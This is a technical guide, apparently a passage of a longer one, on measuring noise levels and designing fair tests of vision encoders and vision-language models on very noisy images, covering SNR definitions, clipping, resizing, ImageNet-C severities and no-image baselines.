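# Testing vision-language and large vision models on very noisy images

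## Image noise and the models being tested

Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of a picture that does not come from the scene. Every camera, scanner and scientific detector adds some. It is too faint to notice in a bright holiday photograph, but a telescope's exposure of a very distant object may consist almost entirely of noise, with a little information about the object. Large vision models learn from millions of pictures, mostly clear photographs, to name objects or answer questions about a scene. Researchers usually test them on clean images or on mild noise. Very noisy images therefore raise the questions of how well these models do, how to measure this, and when claims that they are robust to noise fail.

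### Where noise comes from

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255 or, after rescaling, from 0 to 1. Noise can enter these numbers at several stages. Light arrives as photons, and when the scene is dim or the exposure is short, so few reach each pixel that their number varies noticeably by chance. The sensor converts the photons into electric charge, and its circuits add fluctuations, which are stronger when the sensor is warm. Later, a faulty memory cell or a transmission error can overwrite individual values.

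Gaussian noise adds an independent random value from a bell curve to every pixel. The typical size of that value is the noise standard deviation, or sigma. The result looks much like the even grain in a phone photo taken in a dim room. Shot noise is the random variation in the number of photons a pixel collects. It follows the Poisson distribution, in which the typical deviation is the square root of the average count, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1 percent, while a pixel that collects 9 varies by 3, or a third. Shot noise is worst in night photos taken with a fast shutter. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, like the grain in an ultrasound scan or in the spot of a laser pointer on a wall. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels fully white or black and leaves the rest unchanged, as happens when bits flip while a file is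 being transmitted.

Most tests use artificial versions of these noise types. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that distorts photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in 15 ways at five severities each. The distortions include Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper). Speckle is an extra that developers can use to check a method before the main test, and it is defined only by its link with brightness. Results on it may not carry over to real ultrasound or radar images, where speckle comes from interference between waves that bounce off many small scatterers, and the size of its spots depends on the wavelength and the instrument.

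*ConwayNet* (2026), a study of a neural network with a rule borrowed from the Game of Life, describes how to add noise to an image whose values run from 0 to 1. For Gaussian noise, one adds a random draw with standard deviation *c* to each value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For shot noise, one multiplies each value by *c* to get an expected count, draws a random count from the Poisson distribution with that mean, divides by *c* and clips. For impulse noise, one replaces a fraction *c* of the values, half of them with 0 and half with 1. At the strongest settings, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.20, which is more than the full range from black to white, and impulse noise replaces 90 percent of the values.

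Shot noise gets stronger as counts fall, so its scale decreases instead, from 60 to 0.4. At 0.4, a pure white pixel has an expected count of 0.4. The chance of no count at all is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67 percent, so about two in three white pixels come out black. The others come out white, since even a single count gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, which clips to 1. A mid-grey pixel comes out black about 82 percent of the time, so shades of grey survive only as differences in the density of white dots.

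### When noise is extreme

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of such an image is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, where power means the average of the squared values. Anyone who reports an SNR must also say what counts as signal, since including the picture's average brightness raises the ratio. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, at −10 dB the noise has ten times the signal's power, and at −20 dB it has a hundred times.

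In the sections that follow, noise is extreme when its power is near or above that of the signal, meaning a signal-to-noise ratio of around 0 dB or lower. People often cannot recognise a picture in such noise, but they can tolerate more of it than one might expect. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) showed 20 people greyscale photographs of objects for a fifth of a second each and asked which of 16 categories the object belonged to. Each test image combined the photograph, with weight *w*, and Gaussian noise, with weight 1 − *w*. On average, people reached 50 percent correct at a *w* of 0.255, compared with about 6 percent expected from guessing.

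This weight is a mixing proportion, not an SNR. If the photograph and noise had the same contrast before mixing, a weight of 0.255 would make the noise (0.745/0.255)², or about 8.5, times as powerful as the signal, an SNR of roughly −9 dB. The same people needed a higher weight, 0.315, with cloud-like noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

The amount of noise at which people can still recognise an image also depends on practice. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 people on 800 noisy pictures over four sessions, and afterwards they recognised new pictures in heavier noise than before. In a second experiment, people who practised on animals improved on animals but not on vehicles or household objects. "Unrecognisable to a person" is therefore too loose to define a noise level,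 and a power ratio with a stated signal is a better measure.

### Vision transformers

Many of the large models under test contain a vision transformer, a network design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 patches, each with 768 numbers (256 pixels times three colours). The network multiplies each patch's numbers by a trained matrix to produce a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting sequence of vectors also includes a classification token, which does not correspond to any patch.

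The vectors then exchange information through self-attention. In each layer, the network uses the vectors to compute how much each one should take from every other, then updates each with that weighted mixture. A small network then processes each vector separately. The "Base" version has 12 of these layers and the "Huge" version has 32. The final state of the classification token represents the whole image.

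Noise enters the model at the first matrix multiplication. A matrix that averaged the 256 values of one colour in a patch would reduce independent noise by a factor of 16, because random deviations partly cancel and the average of *n* of them is smaller by the square root of *n*. Broad areas of light and dark would remain. However, the model learns the matrix during training, and averaging has little benefit on clear photographs because it removes useful fine detail.

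### Vision encoders: CLIP and DINOv2

A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. If the encoder is well trained, images with similar content have similar embeddings. Testing an encoder on noise means checking whether the embedding of a noisy image still represents the content of the clean image.

CLIP is a family of encoders trained on captioned images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image network and a text network together. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, which allows more than a billion image-text combinations. Training pulled the embeddings of true pairs together and pushed those of false combinations apart. The only data augmentation was a random square crop,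 so the only noise in the training images was what they already contained when collected.

CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so it can sort images into categories for which it has received no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester writes a short text for each category, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP embeds the texts and the image. The predicted category is the one whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. The wording of the texts affects the result. For example, the word "crane" alone may mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has both. An error on a noisy image can therefore come from a damaged image embedding or from a text that was already a poor match.

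A linear probe tests the image encoder without using text. The tester keeps the encoder frozen, computes embeddings for a set of labelled pictures and trains a simple classifier that can only take weighted sums of the numbers in each embedding. Radford and colleagues preferred this to fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder, because fine-tuning can repair the encoder's weaknesses and so hide them, while a linear classifier is too inflexible to do so. In a noise test, a probe trained only on clean pictures shows whether noisy embeddings stay where the clean ones were, while one trained on noisy pictures shows whether a weighted sum can still recover the information, even if the noise has moved it.

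In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder without captions. They argue that a caption only approximates what an image contains, so an encoder trained on captions may not learn pixel-level detail. They trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. In one task, the two networks receive different crops of the same picture. In the other, the student sees a picture with some patches masked and must match what the teacher computes for those patches from the full picture. The team assembled the training set of 142 million images by searching 1.2 billion web images for ones that resemble pictures in curated collections. Such a search is unlikely to bring in many very noisy images. DINOv2 has no text network, so the zero-shot method does not apply to it and testers generally use a probe.

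Both encoders have successors. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the caption-free approach to 7 billion parameters (values learned in training), compared with 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2. Among caption-trained successors, they name SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Noise results for the original CLIP may not hold for these newer models.

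### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model (VLM) here means a model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In the most common design, as *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes it, a small connector joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The connector, often just a matrix or a two-layer network, converts each one into the kind of vector the language model uses for words; *LatentLens* (2026) gives the same account of how a language model becomes a VLM. The converted vectors are combined with the question's vectors into one sequence, and the language model uses it to generate an answer word by word.

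*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA, an open model, as a minimal example of a vision-language model. It consists of a CLIP encoder, the language model Vicuna and a connector. The first stage of training changes only the connector, using captioned images. The CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout training, so any effect of noise on CLIP's embeddings carries over to the image information LLaVA uses.

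Newer models keep the same overall design but use different components. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a model for European Portuguese, uses a SigLIP 2 encoder and a two-layer connector. It also cuts large images into tiles and encodes them along with a downscaled copy of the whole image. Downscaling usually averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, so the encoder can receive the same photograph at two noise levels.

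The language model in this design receives image vectors, not pixels. When noise has destroyed the content of those vectors, the model can still write a fluent and sometimes correct answer from the wording of the question alone. This makes accuracy on noisy images harder to interpret for a VLM than for an encoder.

### Distribution shift and adversarial perturbations

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018), for example, a network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise was tested on images with uniform noise, in which every pixel changes by a random amount within fixed limits. The two kinds of noise may look equally bad to a person, but robustness to one did not imply robustness to the other. Images of a kind that was absent or very rare in training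 are out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model. A photograph at −10 dB is very probably OOD for CLIP or DINOv2.

Radford and colleagues distinguish synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, from natural shifts, in which the images come from a new source. Adding noise to ImageNet photographs is a synthetic shift, while switching to electron microscope images is a natural one. The distinction matters because techniques that improve results under synthetic shifts have often failed to improve them consistently under natural ones.

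Random noise also differs from an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that someone has computed in order to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, robustness to corruptions is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the probability of a correct answer over corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C*, ideally as often as they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

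$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

the probability that remains after the worst change δ within a size limit *b*. Noise from a sensor has no knowledge of the classifier and will almost never hit on that worst change, so a model may do well on the average and badly on the minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich also met a case that points the other way: a defence against adversarial perturbations that attackers had already broken still made a classifier steadier under ordinary noise and blur. Only random noise is the subject here, and good results on it are no evidence of safety against an attacker.

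## Setting the noise level and checking what reaches the model

Testers usually set the strength of Gaussian noise by choosing sigma. Sigma sets the size of the random values added to a picture, but how much of the picture survives also depends on the picture itself, how the software handles values outside the valid range, and whether the image is resized before it reaches the model. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2 on photographs with Gaussian noise at a sigma of 255, which equals the whole range from black to white. They reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.72 dB, which would mean that signal and noise are about equally strong. Other reasonable calculations give about −6 or −12 dB for the same noise.

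### Two definitions of the signal

Let *x* be the clean value of a pixel on the 0–1 scale and *y* its noisy value. One definition takes the mean squared brightness as the power of the signal:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{brightness}}=\frac{\text{mean of }x^2}{\text{mean of }(y-x)^2}.$$

The other counts only the variance of the picture, which measures how far its pixels differ from their average:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{\text{variance of }x}{\text{variance of the noise}}.$$

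An image's mean squared brightness equals its squared average plus its variance, so for the same noise the brightness SNR is always higher than the contrast SNR. The gap depends on the picture. A photograph with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation (contrast) of 0.27 has a mean squared brightness of 0.25 + 0.073 = 0.323, which is 6.5 dB above its variance. For a scene in thick fog, with an average of 0.7 and a contrast of 0.05, the gap is 23 dB. Noise with a sigma of 0.1 gives the foggy scene a brightness SNR of +17 dB but a contrast SNR of −6 dB. Recognising an object depends on differences between pixels, so the contrast SNR is closer to what a model can use.

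SNR figures in decibels are also ambiguous, because a pixel value can be treated as an amplitude or a power. Decibels are 10 times the logarithm of a power ratio or, since power is proportional to the square of amplitude, 20 times the logarithm of an amplitude ratio. Image-processing software usually treats pixel values as amplitudes and squares them to get power, but a pixel value also represents an amount of light, which is already a power. If the average brightness is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the SNR is 20 dB under the first convention and 10 dB under the second. A camera specification of "20 dB" may therefore mean 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. Industry standards for camera sensitivity use plain ratios, with 40 to 1 as excellent and 10 to 1 as acceptable. The decibel figures below all use squared pixel values.

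### What clipping does to the number

An ordinary image file cannot store values darker than black or brighter than white, so software clips them, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. Clipping affects few pixels under mild noise but most of them at a sigma of 255.

Take a mid-grey pixel, *x* = 0.5, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is 255 on the other scale. Before clipping, the signal power is 0.25 and the noise power is 1, so the brightness SNR is −6.0 dB. The noisy value stays in range only if the random value *z* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens 38.3 percent of the time. In the other 61.7 percent of cases the pixel turns fully black or fully white, and the error is exactly 0.5, however large *z* was. With φ for the density of the bell curve, the mean squared error after clipping is

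$$\int_{-0.5}^{0.5}z^2\varphi(z)\,dz+0.617\times 0.5^2\approx 0.031+0.154=0.185.$$

Clipping reduces the noise power from 1 to 0.185, which raises the brightness SNR to 0.25/0.185 = 1.35, or +1.3 dB. This is an increase of more than 7 dB, but clipping does not restore any information to the image.

Clipping also reduces the picture's contrast. If a clean pixel becomes slightly brighter, the noisy pixel changes only in the 38.3 percent of cases where it is not clipped to black or white, so a small difference between two greys shrinks, on average, to 38 percent of its size. Black pixels now average 0.32 and white ones 0.68. An image with a contrast of 0.27 keeps about 0.10 of it, which is a variance of 0.0107. Dividing by the noise variance of 0.185 gives 0.058, or −12.4 dB. Without clipping, the contrast SNR would have been 0.27² to 1, or −11.4 dB, so clipping makes this measure slightly worse,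 even though it greatly improves the other one.

With even stronger noise, the brightness SNR of a clipped image becomes uninformative. As sigma grows without limit, every pixel becomes black or white with equal probability and nothing of the scene remains. The squared error of a mid-grey pixel is then 0.25, so its brightness SNR is 0 dB, the lowest it can go. The contrast SNR has no such limit. In brightness SNR, only 1.3 dB separates a sigma of 255 from pure static.

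### The SNR figures of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues do clip. Their formulas limit every noisy value to the range from 0 to 1, and they warn that at high noise levels much of the noise signal may be lost for good this way. They calculated the SNR on the raw images, before any resizing or cropping. For the training set of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, they report these values:

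| Noise | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, sigma 50 / 100 / 255 | 8.84 dB | 4.09 dB | 0.43 dB |
| Shot, scale 10 / 3 / 1 | 8.55 dB | 4.16 dB | 0.58 dB |
| Speckle, sigma 102 / 178.5 / 255 | 9.17 dB | 5.59 dB | 4.00 dB |

These figures fit a brightness SNR measured after clipping. The speckle row is the clearest evidence. Speckle noise adds *x* times a random value with standard deviation *c*, so without clipping the brightness SNR would be *x*²/(*x*²*c*²) = 1/*c*² for any picture. At a sigma of 255, *c* is 1, so the SNR would be 0 dB, but the reported value is 4.00 dB. The Gaussian row is also consistent with clipping. Raising sigma from 50 to 255 multiplies the unclipped noise power by 26, an increase of 14.2 dB, but the reported SNR falls by only 8.4 dB.

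The picture set also affects the reported SNR, though less. At a sigma of 255, the SNR ranges from 0.19 dB on the ImageNet-100 validation images to 0.78 dB on the full ImageNet training images. The 0.72 dB figure is the average for the full set's training and validation images. By the contrast definition, with a contrast of 0.27, the same images are at about −12 dB, well inside the range of extreme noise. Lu and colleagues describe their SNR values as common in real, noisy medical images. That comparison needs care because medical imaging has several definitions of SNR, and the SNR of a detector that does not clip its readings has no floor near 0 dB.

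### Why some of the picture survives

At −12 dB the noise has about 17 times the power of the remaining contrast, yet the noisy image still contains a good deal of the scene. The reason is averaging. Suppose *n* neighbouring pixels have the same clean value, and each has independent noise with variance σ². Variances of independent values add up, and dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the noise in their average has variance

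$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,(n\sigma^2)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging *n* pixels leaves the signal unchanged, so the SNR rises by a factor of *n*, or 10 log₁₀ *n* decibels. For the 256 pixels in a vision transformer's 16-by-16 patch, the gain is 24 dB. In the clipped example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 in one pixel and 0.027 in a patch average, while the remaining contrast is about 0.10. Averaging each patch of a 224-by-224-pixel image therefore produces a fairly clean picture of 14 by 14 grey blocks, with an SNR of almost +12 dB.

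The 24 dB gain is an upper limit, since it assumes that patches differ from one another as much as single pixels do. In a real photograph, some of the contrast is fine detail inside the patches, and averaging removes it along with the noise. If half the picture's variance lies inside patches, the gain falls to 21 dB. Averaging also does not undo clipping. The averages converge to a picture with reduced contrast, where black is at 0.32 and white at 0.68, although the greys keep their order.

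The rule also depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. If the noise in any two pixels of the patch has correlation ρ, the variance of the patch average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the gain for 256 pixels from 24 dB to about 10 dB. This fits Jang, McCormack and Tong's finding that people needed more signal in cloud-like noise than in independent noise. Two kinds of noise with the same sigma, clipping and SNR per pixel can therefore leave very different amounts of usable image information.

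### Noise before and after resizing

Most models take images of a fixed or limited size, so software shrinks a large photograph first. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, with weights that add up to 1, and its noise variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. If a photograph shrinks from 1,344 to 336 pixels per side by plain averaging, each new pixel combines 16 old ones. Noise with a sigma of 60 on the 0–255 scale drops to 15, and the SNR rises by 12 dB. Noise added after the resizing keeps its full sigma of 60. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one, so it doesn't reduce the noise.

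*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) shows that resizing can remove most of the noise or blur before an image reaches a VLM. The experiment tested whether models answered from the image or from expectation when shown an unexpected object, such as an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise in steps, up to a sigma of 60, and fitted a statistical model in which one weight shows how strongly image clarity affects the answer. For three models with fixed inputs of 336 or 224 pixels, this weight was close to zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01) when they degraded the full-size images before resizing. When they resized the images first and then applied the same levels, it rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. A tester who had run only the first version might have wrongly reported that these models were hardly sensitive to noise or blur.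 Two models that handle image size differently, Llama-3.2 and Emu3, showed the same pattern. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that noise levels should refer to pixels at the model's input.

Lu and colleagues added noise before resizing because noise from a real device also comes before resizing. This is reasonable, but it makes the noise level at the model's input vary between images. With the same initial sigma, a photograph shrunk from 512 to 256 pixels per side by averaging gains 6 dB, while one that is already 256 pixels wide gains nothing.

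Enlarging an image causes the opposite problem. When a 32 by 32 pixel image is enlarged to 224 by 224, each noisy value becomes a block of about 7 by 7 pixels. A 16 by 16 patch then covers only about five independent noise values, so averaging over it improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 7 dB instead of 24 dB.

With commercial models the resizing happens on the provider's side. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the rules from documentation and checked them against the number of tokens (the units in which a service counts an image) that each service reported. For a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the averaging rule turns their sizes into approximate gains in SNR:

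| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Gain if resizing averages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | none |
| Qwen, default | 4,000 × 3,008 | almost none |
| Gemini, default | about 2,300 pixels wide | about 5 dB |
| Claude, current models | 2,212 × 1,659 | about 5 dB |
| OpenAI, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | about 7 dB |
| Claude, earlier models | 1,270 × 952 | about 10 dB |

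Vohra and Xu estimated the width for Gemini from the smallest text the model could read. Sending one noisy file to all of these services would test them at noise levels up to 10 dB apart. A photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels would not reach every model, because OpenAI's default setting rejects it.

The remedy is to shrink the clean photograph to a size that no service will change, and then add the noise. Claude's interface can return an error instead of silently shrinking an oversized image. File size limits also matter. Vohra and Xu had to convert 89 files over 20 megabytes to JPEG before sending them, and noisy images reach such limits sooner because random values compress poorly.

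### Shot noise and photon counts

Shot noise has no sigma of its own, because its strength follows from the amount of light. A count that averages *N* photons typically deviates by √*N*, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}}=\sqrt{N},$$

and the power ratio is its square, *N*. That makes 40 dB for 10,000 photons, 9.5 dB for 9 and 0 dB for a single one. Doubling √*N* takes four times as much light. Adding up the counts of 256 pixels has the same effect as 256 times the exposure on one pixel, which is the averaging rule again, with the same 24 dB.

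In the usual simulation, the scale is the average photon count of a white pixel. At the strongest setting used by Lu and colleagues, the scale is 1, so a mid-grey pixel collects half a photon on average. It comes out black 61 percent of the time and, after clipping, white the rest. The squared error is 0.25 in both cases, so the pixel's brightness SNR is 0 dB, the same as for pure static. Lu and colleagues report 0.58 dB for whole images. Again, this SNR does not reflect that averaging over many pixels would still recover the greys.

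The name of a noise type is not enough to reproduce it, because different formulas go by the name of Poisson or shot noise. The supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* gives a formula for Poisson noise that adds a random count with a fixed mean to every pixel. As written, that noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas, and it brightens the whole picture. In the simulation above, the noise depends on the brightness of each pixel and does not change the average until clipping begins.

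### ImageNet-C and its five levels

Many tests skip these choices by using ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from ImageNet's validation images and saved the distorted versions as lightly compressed JPEG files. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the dataset, lists the images at 224 by 224 pixels. An encoder that takes images of this size receives the noise without averaging, as long as the test software does not resize the files.

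The levels are in the program code. YAMLE, a library that adapts the original code, uses standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for Gaussian noise on normal-size images, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The table compares these levels with a sigma of 255. Both SNRs are calculated after clipping, using the mid-grey pixel for the brightness SNR and an image with a contrast of 0.27 for the contrast SNR.

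| Level | Sigma, 0–1 scale | Sigma, 0–255 scale | Brightness SNR | Contrast SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 15.9 dB | 10.6 dB |
| ImageNet-C, 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 12.4 dB | 7.0 dB |
| ImageNet-C, 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 8.9 dB | 3.5 dB |
| ImageNet-C, 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 6.1 dB | 0.3 dB |
| ImageNet-C, 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 4.0 dB | −3.2 dB |
| Sigma 255 | 1.00 | 255 | 1.3 dB | −12.4 dB |

Only the top two levels of ImageNet-C have a contrast SNR near or below 0 dB. A sigma of 255 is 2.6 times that of level 5, the top level, and gives about seven times the noise power before clipping. The two differ by 9 dB in contrast SNR but by less than 3 dB in brightness SNR. The middle Gaussian setting of Lu and colleagues, a sigma of 100, is almost the same as level 5. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles extreme noise, especially because the standard score adds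 up the errors from all five levels.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, stops even earlier. It leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. How the images look is a weak reason for a cut-off. Volunteers in Jang, McCormack and Tong's study still named half the objects correctly at roughly −9 dB, though they chose from only 16 categories, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

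"Level 5" also means different amounts of noise in different versions of the benchmark. In the YAMLE code, its standard deviation is 0.38 for normal images, 0.18 for 64-by-64 images and 0.10 for 32-by-32 images, so the noise power differs by a factor of 14 between the first and the last. Shrinking the normal images does not solve this, because it also weakens the noise. By the averaging rule, going from 224 to 64 pixels would lower the noise by about 11 dB and reduce a sigma of 0.38 to about 0.11, which is below the 0.18 used in the ready-made 64-pixel version. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), which studied networks with 64-pixel inputs, used the ready-made version out of concern that downscaling would alter the distortions.

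### Compression and repeatability

JPEG compression saves space by simplifying fine detail, and independent noise is almost entirely fine detail, so compression can have a large effect on a model's results. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a network, trained with added Gaussian noise, that classified 57 percent of images correctly at level 5 when the noisy images went straight from memory to the network, but only 10 percent on the released JPEG files with the same nominal noise. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence to "submarine" with 52 percent, although a person can hardly see a difference between the two images. This was a single network trained on uncompressed noise, so the gap may be smaller for CLIP or DINOv2. It is still large enough that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution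 Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats noise in memory and noise from the released files as separate distortions.

According to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the released files because everyone then tests on identical images. Noise generated in memory differs from run to run unless the tester fixes the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random values. No released files exist for noise levels beyond those in ImageNet-C, so it is best to generate the noise once with a recorded seed and save the images in a lossless format such as PNG, which keeps them identical across tests without lossy compression.

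A few seeds are better than one, since a single draw of noise may spare or hide an important detail. *SwordBench* uses five for its noise tests. A model can also read the same image differently each time. Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their test images a second time, and 84 to 100 percent of the repeated readings matched the first, depending on the model and setting. Sending the same noisy file several times shows how much of the spread comes from the model rather than the noise.

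### Measuring and reporting the level

With an open model, the tester can measure how much noise reaches it. To do so, the tester adds the noise to a uniform mid-grey image and passes it through the model's image processor. Processors usually subtract a fixed average and divide by a fixed number, so the tester must reverse these steps before computing the standard deviation of the result. For a sigma of 255 with clipping, the standard deviation should be 0.43 on the 0–1 scale. If it is 0.11, the processor has averaged about 16 pixels into one. A correlation between neighbouring pixels is another sign that resizing has smoothed the noise.

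For others to repeat a test or compare it with their own, a report must state:

- the noise law, as a formula, and whether each pixel and colour gets its own random value
- sigma, or the photon count for shot noise, with the brightness scale
- whether the software clips the values, and to what range
- the order of resizing, adding noise, clipping and saving, with the image size at each step and the file format
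- the definition of SNR, and the step at which the tester measured it
- the random seeds and the number of noisy versions per image

For the worked example, this could read: "After resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, we added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel and colour channel, with sigma 1.0 on the 0–1 scale. We then clipped the values to 0–1 and saved the result as PNG. The contrast SNR after clipping was −12.4 dB. We made one noisy version with each of seeds 1 to 5."

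## Choosing questions, controls and scores

If a vision-language model answers 88 percent of questions correctly on clean photographs and 86 percent on noisy ones, it may have recognised the scenes despite the noise, or it may have guessed from the wording. A question like "What colour is the banana?" has a likely answer without any picture. To tell which happened, a tester needs to know the model's accuracy without the images.

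### What the image contributes

The no-image baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when the tester removes the image and keeps the question and the answer options. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of VLMs on 49 kinds of image distortion, build two measures on it. Visual gain is clean accuracy minus no-image accuracy. Relative corruption error (RCE) is the drop in accuracy divided by the visual gain:

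$$\mathrm{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{noisy}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%.$$

An RCE of 0 means that the noise did not hurt the model's performance. At 100 percent, the model does no better with the noisy image than with no image, and above 100 percent it does worse.

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, correctly answers 85.3 percent of the questions in MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning. With no image it gets 41.2 percent right, so its visual gain is 44.1 points. Strong shot noise lowers its accuracy by 12.9 points, which is 15 percent of its original accuracy but 29 percent of its visual gain (12.9/44.1).

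The significance of a drop in score depends on the question set. Across nine models, the average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each. A drop of 5 points is 11 percent of the average visual gain on MMBench and 42 percent on MMMU-Pro. Even noise that destroyed every image would usually lower a model's MMMU-Pro score by only about 12 points, which could be mistaken for robustness.

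RCE becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro. Two distortions lower its score by 7.4 points, an RCE of 104 percent, and Saxena and colleagues call them truly adversarial. But the difference between 7.1 and 7.4 points is one or two questions. The same model's average RCE over all distortions is −6.8 percent, meaning its score rose on average when the images were distorted. The images probably contributed too little for the ratio to mean much. A report should give the score drop and the visual gain next to the RCE.

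### Questions that need the image, and the right part of it

Question sets also differ in how much detail they require. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) mixed images with random noise at a weight of 75 percent. They used POPE, which has yes/no questions about whether an object is present, and MME, a broader benchmark. The RCE values here follow from their accuracies.

| Model and question set | Clean | No image | 75% noise | RCE |
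|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, POPE | 96% | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MME | 92% | 54% | 81% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B, POPE | 94% | 57% | 54% | 108% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MME | 83% | 56% | 73% | 37% |

On POPE, this noise removes most or all of the benefit of having the image. A tester who saw only the MME results would conclude that both models handle the noise fairly well.

A model can also answer some questions about an object from the rest of the image. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object's pixels. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 96 percent of them before the masking and 90 percent after. The blacked-out area still showed the object's outline, but the model answered "yes" to 74 percent even when a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings. The rest of the scene was often enough, since a kitchen,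 for example, suggests a refrigerator. This matters for noise tests because the broad layout of a scene survives averaging over patches far better than small objects do. A model may therefore seem to recognise objects in heavy noise when it recognises only the kind of place. Masking the object shows how many answers come from the surroundings.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, designed questions that leave less room for guessing. They studied fog and murky water, but the design also applies to noise. After degrading each image, they drew a red box around one object, so that the box stayed visible, and asked which of four options was inside. In a pilot study, models that saw only a blank grey image scored 11 to 16 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something about the options was making the models less likely to pick the right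 answer. Fauzan and Surya then selected the incorrect options so that each category appeared as an incorrect option about as often as it appeared as the answer. Accuracy on blank images rose to between 24 and 30 percent. As a further control, they paired each question with the clean photograph from another question, which gave the model an ordinary picture without the relevant content. Accuracy was 25 to 29 percent.

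They also tried yes/no questions about the object in the box. In the thickest fog, three models answered "no" to almost every question. They got 0 or 1 percent right when the correct answer was "yes" and 99 or 100 percent when it was "no", which averages to 50 percent, the same as random guessing. Testers who use yes/no questions should therefore report accuracy separately for each correct answer. Questions with four or more options leave more room between chance and a perfect score.

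### Mean corruption error and answer flips

ImageNet-C made another score popular, the mean corruption error (mCE). It compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. For each distortion *c*, one adds up the model's error rates *E* at all severities *s* and divides by the sum of the reference model's error rates *R*. The mCE is the average of these ratios over all *N* distortions:

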